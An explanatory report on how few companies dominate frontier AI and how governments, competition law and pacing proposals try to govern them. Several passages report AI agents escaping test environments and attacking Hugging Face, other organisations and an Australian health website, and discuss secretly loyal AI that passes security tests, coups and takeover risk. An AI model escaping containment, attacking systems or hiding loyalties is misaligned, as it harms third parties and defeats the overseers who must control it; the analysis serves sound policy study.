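Shah and Kalia report that SpaceX had just bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. Cursor's contract with OpenAI let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed to end Cursor's access on November 12, after the longest notice the contract provided for. OpenAI also refused to supply future models, beginning with GPT-6 Astra.

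OpenAI's stated reason was that it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since it sells a competing programming tool, Codex, and SpaceX was already training a model with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that AI developers now use access to their models against competitors. The two reasons are hard to separate, because a customer that breaks the terms could use a model's answers to train a competing model. In 2025, Anthropic had already cut off most direct access to its models for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

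Despite the decision, programmers can still connect Cursor to supported OpenAI models through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC. Cursor can also offer models from other developers, and it now has an owner that trains its own models. A small company whose product depends on one developer's model would be in a much weaker position.

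## What control do governments have over frontier developers?

As of December 2026, the European Commission can demand a frontier developer's documents, test its models, fine it and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. The United States has no federal law specifically for frontier AI. Some states have such laws, and the federal government has used export rules and its own purchases to pressure developers. Both governments also rely on the companies they regulate, since neither builds frontier systems.

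### Why regulate computing power?

A regulator needs something it can find, measure and, if necessary, withhold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power meets these requirements better than data, algorithms or skilled people do.

Large training runs are easy to detect, unlike algorithms, which fit on a memory stick. To do 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. These draw some 47 megawatts, as much as about 39,000 American homes.

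Chips are also excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep them from somebody. This is harder with a dataset or an algorithm, because once it leaks, anyone can copy it and the owner can't get it back. Chips are easy to count, unlike a researcher's talent, which has no good unit. Finally, few companies make advanced chips or the machines that print them, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful. Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four properties and rate no other input high on any.

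Sastry and 18 co-authors suggested that governments could keep an international register of AI chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or require several parties to consent to such runs. They presented these as ideas to explore and disagreed about which were desirable. Five of them, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover, but the physical facts behind their argument are easy to check.

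Regulating AI through computing power works better for training than for use. A finished model can run on a few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy of an open-weight or stolen model. Small specialised models can be dangerous too. Sastry and colleagues still advise against regulating small-scale computing, because monitoring it would threaten privacy and give whoever controls the chips too much power.

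### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

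| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Apertus | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The table also illustrates the main objection to compute thresholds, which is that a more capable model can fall below a threshold that a less capable one exceeds. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, yet only GPT-4 is above the European threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of nearly 3 each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Kimi K2.5 is a more worrying case, because it roughly matches Grok 4 on the same index but probably took too little compute to reach even the European threshold.

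Longer reasoning weakens the thresholds further, because it improves a finished model's answers without adding to its training compute.

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to identify models worth examining. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, whereas dangerous abilities show up only in later tests. The most capable systems also still tend to come from the developers with the most compute, who use the same efficiency gains to build better models. California counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards the compute total. The Commission can change its threshold and can designate models that fall below it.

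This reply is convincing for the leading developers, whose newest models are probably far above both thresholds. It is less convincing for companies that follow closely behind with much less compute. The Commission can designate their models individually, but it first has to find out what each model can do, and the threshold was supposed to avoid that work.

### The European Commission's powers

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or to its source code. A company that ignores a request for documents or gives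 misleading answers also risks a fine.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It already had a serious case to investigate, because in July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations in similar circumstances.

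Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still had no overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The reporting requirement is therefore little help with incidents that the developers haven't noticed.

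The agents escaped from models that were still in testing, so the case also raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to such models. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. No court has ruled on this.

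In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The fines would be noticeable but affordable. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine of 3% based on that year would be at least $1 billion. It owes its suppliers about 70 times that amount in the year to September 2027. Ordering a company to withdraw its model would hurt it more, but European customers would lose access to the model and have few European alternatives. The Commission may also hesitate because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports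 that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

### State laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about how much revenue Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

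New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state can approve a model before release or order its withdrawal. The developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can punish it for breaking the plan or lying about it. These laws are still useful, because a company under commercial pressure can't quietly drop a promise it has published.

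These state AI laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He can't repeal them by executive order, but Congress could override them.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It encourages companies to adopt internal controls during training, appoint a team to stop their systems from breaking into other systems, and hire an outside auditor. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the auditor reports to the company's own committee, which Mark Zuckerberg said would be its board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks the agreement.

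| Measure | What it can compel a developer to do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provide documents, allow tests, reduce risks, withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster reporting | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
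| White House accord | Nothing | None |

Görgen's account of OpenAI's behaviour suggests why voluntary reporting is a weak substitute for a legal duty. By his account, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system. It told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox, and days later left the case off its published list of incidents. Görgen is a critic of the accord, and an outside audit could still be useful if the directors act on it.

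### Export controls on chips

Governments have used access to computing power as a means of control most forcefully against China. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers, saying it wanted to keep China from using them for military systems. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies.

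The first rules applied to chips that exceeded two limits. One was on the speed of connections to other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second. The other was on a score for computing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia kept this speed in the H800 but cut the connections to 400 gigabytes per second, which made the chip legal to sell to China under that rule. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on H800s.

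A year later the government closed this gap by dropping the condition about connections. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of about 2,400. The H20 is slow at training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it useful for running finished models. The government blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed that decision in the summer. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Allowing those sales is hard to reconcile with a policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

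The controls have clearly limited China's supply of chips, and Huawei can't yet make up the difference. Chinese companies might have bought less than American ones anyway, but DeepSeek's chief executive blamed the restrictions rather than a lack of money.

The effect on Chinese models is less clear. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested about two. Both organisations have an interest in the answer. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises a Politeia Research Foundation article in which Emanuele Rossi compares these figures. By either estimate, a large disadvantage in chips has produced a gap of months, partly because Chinese developers learned to use their chips efficiently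 and could build on methods and models that others had published. The chip shortage may do more to limit how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

In June 2026 the United States restricted a model instead of chips, ordering the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds. Sevenard and Cook (2026) note in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that the order also covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic. So even without a federal law on frontier AI, the government can act quickly against a developer on security grounds, but such orders are much less predictable than published rules.

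### Competition law

Competition authorities can prevent some mergers and punish companies that abuse their market power. In the United States, a company must notify the authorities before a large purchase of shares or assets and then wait while they decide whether to sue. AI companies have often achieved much of the same result without a purchase by licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its leading staff.

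Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) lists several examples. Microsoft paid $650 million in such a deal with Inflection in 2024, and Google paid $2.7 billion in one with Character.AI. Google spent $2.4 billion on staff and technology from Windsurf in 2025. That December, Nvidia agreed to pay the chip designer Groq $20 billion for an officially non-exclusive licence, and some of Groq's executives joined Nvidia.

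Competition authorities can treat a deal as a merger even if it isn't structured as one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Partnerships are harder to review because merger law depends heavily on who controls a company, and a cloud supplier can have a great deal of power over a developer without controlling it. In 2025 the same authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

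A financial crash could make the problem worse. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, compares AI with the railways in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) and warns that a bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Something like this happened in the 1890s, when railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems. Competition authorities are also in a weak position during a crash, because they may have to choose between allowing a merger and letting the weaker company close.

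Weeks after that warning, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). No leading developer has failed so far. If one did, the most likely buyers would be companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which have large profits from other businesses. The companies bought could include frontier developers, since Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay its suppliers far more than it currently earns.

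*After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, proposes that Congress turn data centres left unused by a crash into a public cloud. It also proposes separating parts of the AI business through a law modelled on the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. A public cloud would give smaller developers cheap computing, but Congress would have to act before private buyers took the sites.

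### Governments that need the developers

Governments also buy AI that they can't easily make themselves. Rossi writes that states keep their legal and military power but depend on "technological capabilities they often neither develop nor own". At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Sam Altman held separate meetings with heads of government. The meetings show how much attention governments pay to developers, but not that governments do what developers want.

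A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested how much control the government has over a frontier developer. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the department worth up to $200 million. The department later insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

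In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply chain risk. The label, previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries, can prevent defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law.

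The department could punish Anthropic but had not managed to change the company's terms. The department also needed time to replace Claude, and Trump allowed six months. It had more leverage than it would have had with a single supplier, because within hours of Trump's order OpenAI agreed to provide models for classified work. The two sides still had some contact. In September, Amodei had dinner with Trump and attended the White House lunch where companies signed the accord, according to Görgen.

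Other governments have less bargaining power. They can regulate sales in their own countries, but they can't order an American developer to keep supplying them if Washington forbids it, as happened to European users of Fable 5. The European Commission acknowledged in July that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that outsiders often can't see how access decisions are made. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that countries in this position can't match the United States or China in every part of AI and shouldn't try to be self-sufficient. They can still try to avoid depending on one supplier, for example by keeping enough chips and skilled staff to run open-weight models themselves.

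## Is it safer or more dangerous to have few frontier developers?

A handful of developers can agree on safety limits more easily than dozens can, but each of them also has more power if nobody stops it. People who mainly fear accidents or losing control of AI therefore have reason to prefer few developers, while those who mainly fear what a company or a government might do with AI have reason to prefer many. Much of the disagreement depends on whether AI systems that do AI research would turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one.

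### Why few might be safer

An agreement can fail if a single party breaks it. Suppose each developer independently has a 95% chance of keeping a promise not to train a certain kind of model until its safeguards are ready. With five developers, the chance that all of them keep the promise is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With twenty, it is about 36%. Five companies are also easier to inspect than twenty.

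A developer with few close rivals may also lose less by delaying a model to test it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this mathematically, with n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

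A team gets a value of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

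s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

With µ = 1, e = 0.5 and five teams, s is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With two teams, s is 1 and there is no risk. The formulas for the other cases give these risks, again with e = 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2% | 0.5% |
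| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

A race to build advanced AI is usually more dangerous with more teams. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With n teams, the average lead is µ / (n + 1), so if µ = 6, it is 2 for two teams and 1 for five. Frontier developers are probably closest to this case, because benchmarks and public releases show them roughly how good their rivals are, so the model mostly supports having fewer of them.

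Even two rivals can be dangerous, though. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus, its one main competitor, led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result. The model also counts every working AI as a success, whatever its owner does with it, so it covers accidents but not abuse of power.

### The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

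Developers did slow down in 2026, at first separately. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

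The pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without an agreement. But OpenAI stopped after its own safeguards had visibly failed, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would give up its lead over a danger that had not yet caused any harm.

An informal show of hands suggests that people expect the leading AI developer to delay by about one month for extra safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked an audience of about a hundred people, around 40% of them from frontier companies, how far ahead the leading company would be once it had fully automated its research. He then asked how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article. This is only a rough impression,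 because the audience was small and Kokotajlo is known for his warnings about AI.

On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that developers slow down together, but not halt. He wanted to give them time to test and secure their best models before releasing them or using them to build the next ones. Under his plan, independent evaluators would first work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards, and governments would eventually reach a global agreement.

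Having few frontier developers made it easy to get a response to the idea of a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of it within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, urged the whole industry in November to leave its "default path". But a company that endorses a slowdown gives up nothing until it has to delay something, and the White House accord that several companies signed later in September is not binding.

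Trump had also rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and only a few months behind the leading models, so a longer American pause could let Chinese developers catch up. But the pause might slow them down too, since they learn from the leaders, though nobody knows by how much.

### When does coordination become collusion?

A joint slowdown may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and a court could treat a promise to slow development as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Holland & Knight point out that a law protecting joint research offers only partial protection. Amodei had asked for a waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits. Nine days after his essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal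 agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had already coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

The suspicion is reasonable because a slowdown could be profitable even if no company cared about safety. If an agreement had let every developer cut its computing for training, research and internal use by a third without losing customers, Anthropic would have saved about $2 billion in the first half of 2026. Its long contracts would have delayed some of that saving. Still, we can't infer much about a company's motives from its support for a slowdown.

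Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow. That lead can't fully explain why Anthropic wants a slowdown, since its rivals also endorsed the idea, but all of them would benefit if newcomers found it harder to catch up. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicts that heavy regulation would have that effect. Regulators can reduce this problem by exempting small companies from the heaviest duties, as California does.

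The same article questions whether the evaluators would be independent. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face attack, says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Anthropic also agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate Anthropic, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep its customer happy.

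In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. A narrow exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only safety tests and limits on training, barred discussion of prices and customers, and required a public official to attend. Amodei himself wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective way to set the pace, since it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

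### How AI could make a coup easier

Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out decisions, and workers to produce the goods and income that the state taxes. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies the effects of AI on free societies, argues that this dependence has given ordinary people bargaining power. He thinks they could lose it if machines did the fighting and data centres produced the revenue.

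The same kind of dependence protects people inside companies. If AI systems had done most of the work at OpenAI in 2023, its board could have let the staff leave instead of taking Altman back.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems trained to obey one person. People could then no longer stop a coup by refusing orders or going on strike, and the new ruler would not need to keep supporters happy afterwards.

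A company's leader could also train AI systems with a secret loyalty. They would pass security tests and appear to follow the law, but act for the leader once an army had installed them in its weapons. If AI systems already did the company's research, the leader could tell them to build this loyalty into the next generation without any employee knowing, and each generation could then pass it on.

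A third danger is exclusive access. If only a few people could use the best system for planning, persuasion and hacking, they could gain power step by step until they were able to seize the rest of it.

No existing system is known to be able to do all this, and armies have good reasons to be careful with weapons that need no human operator. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to become less careful if countries fear falling behind each other. They recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and wider access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that one disloyal supplier could not control them all. Governments can do this only if several developers have systems good enough to buy.

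Some dangers of this kind would remain even with more developers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence without a coup, because companies and states no longer needed their work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content. Competition could speed this up, because organisations that kept people in charge might lose to those that did not.

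### How likely is extreme concentration?

Economic power is still fairly widely spread. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of the world's output. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $68 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of world output.

Any estimate of how concentrated power will become is a guess. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*.

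Most of that risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. They are less likely because a company would have to get past its own government, which could notice the danger and has the means to stop it.

These numbers are very uncertain. The author says they have wide ranges and combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Small changes to those inputs can change the result a lot. If a route requires four steps and each has a 50% chance, the total is 6%, but at 60% per step it is 13%. The 23% also applies only if both assumptions hold, so it isn't the overall chance of such an outcome. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of both holding would count this as a 14% risk.

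The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages. If heads of government are the larger danger, merging all developers into one national project would end the race between companies but could make concentration worse. According to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, and that he would prefer joint oversight by several democracies.

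### When a lead of months becomes a large one

Several companies now have systems of similar ability, which limits what any one of them can do. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this balance may not last once AI systems do most AI research. The leader might still be only three months ahead, but far more progress would happen in three months.

Algorithmic progress can be used to estimate how much faster research would increase the value of a lead. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much compute. If research went ten times faster, the same lead would contain thirty months of progress at the old rate, equivalent to about 16 times as much compute. Rivals would speed up too, but three months later.

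Police and armies might then have to rely on the leader's AI, because no other system could protect them against it. Or the leader could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. Having several companies at the same level would prevent this, but Cotra acknowledges that a closer race leaves less time for safety work. The racing model gives the same result.

She therefore suggests two other rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would keep one company from having a hidden advantage, but would also give criminals earlier access to powerful models. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. Both rules need outside inspectors to check that companies comply.

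Outside scrutiny becomes harder as fewer companies develop frontier AI. If a company never releases its best models, customers and academics can't test them. Employees can also give warnings, but a company that replaced most of them with AI would have fewer people who could refuse an order or talk to the authorities.

### Would wide access be safer?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend a third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They would rather make society better able to resist and recover from harm than restrict who can have powerful models. They argue that restrictions are hard to enforce, and that if everybody depends on a few models, one flaw can affect everybody.

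Their argument is easiest to see with phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into giving away a password. A model can't distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a shop's. Email filters, browsers and banks can do more to stop the attack, whichever model wrote the text. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two environmental policy writers who claim no special knowledge of AI, similarly argues that new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies than people think.

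The main objection to releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. The developer can't block a dangerous user, and anybody with the weights can train away the safeguards. Suppose ten people in the world want to use such a model for a mass killing and each has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. If the model were available only through an API and the developer blocked nine of the ten, the chance would be 5%.

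Resilience could reduce the risk just as much. If better defences cut each person's chance of success from 5% to 0.5%, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds would also be about 5%. This depends on whether society can defend itself well enough in time. That is plausible for hacking, because the same models help programmers find and repair flaws. Open-weight models also lag behind the best closed models, which gives defenders a few months to use the closed models first, although hospitals and small companies often install repairs late. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because vaccinating the world's population takes longer than distributing a software update.

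Accidents have happened with closed models too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The attack shows that a developer can keep a model's parameters secret and still fail to control the model, though this doesn't answer the objection about misuse.

### Will AI-run research widen the lead?

The racing model and the 23% estimate together can't settle the question, because each leaves out the danger that the other measures. In the model, a working AI is always a good outcome, while the estimate assumes that AI systems do what their owners want. Anyone weighing both dangers also needs a view on how quickly AI will speed up its own development.

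Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates research. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at around one half if developers build AI as fast as they can, and thinks they should probably slow down now. If he is right about the speed, a slowdown matters more than the number of developers, because one developer could soon pull far ahead and society would have little time to build defences.

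If a shortage of chips slows research, the case for several developers and for resilience is stronger, because even the largest developer uses only a small part of the world's AI chips and rivals would still have the means to follow. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* treats the speed of self-improvement as unknown, saying it could stall for lack of compute or accelerate rapidly.

An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would therefore not be enough to determine whether it is safer to have few frontier developers. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that AI will be doing half of office jobs less than ten years after the first AI able to do 90% of them.

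The most useful evidence would show how much of the developers' research AI already does and whether this speeds up their progress. *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wants companies to tell the government how much of this work they have automated. If the leading developer was starting to increase its lead, such reports could show this while governments still had time to respond.
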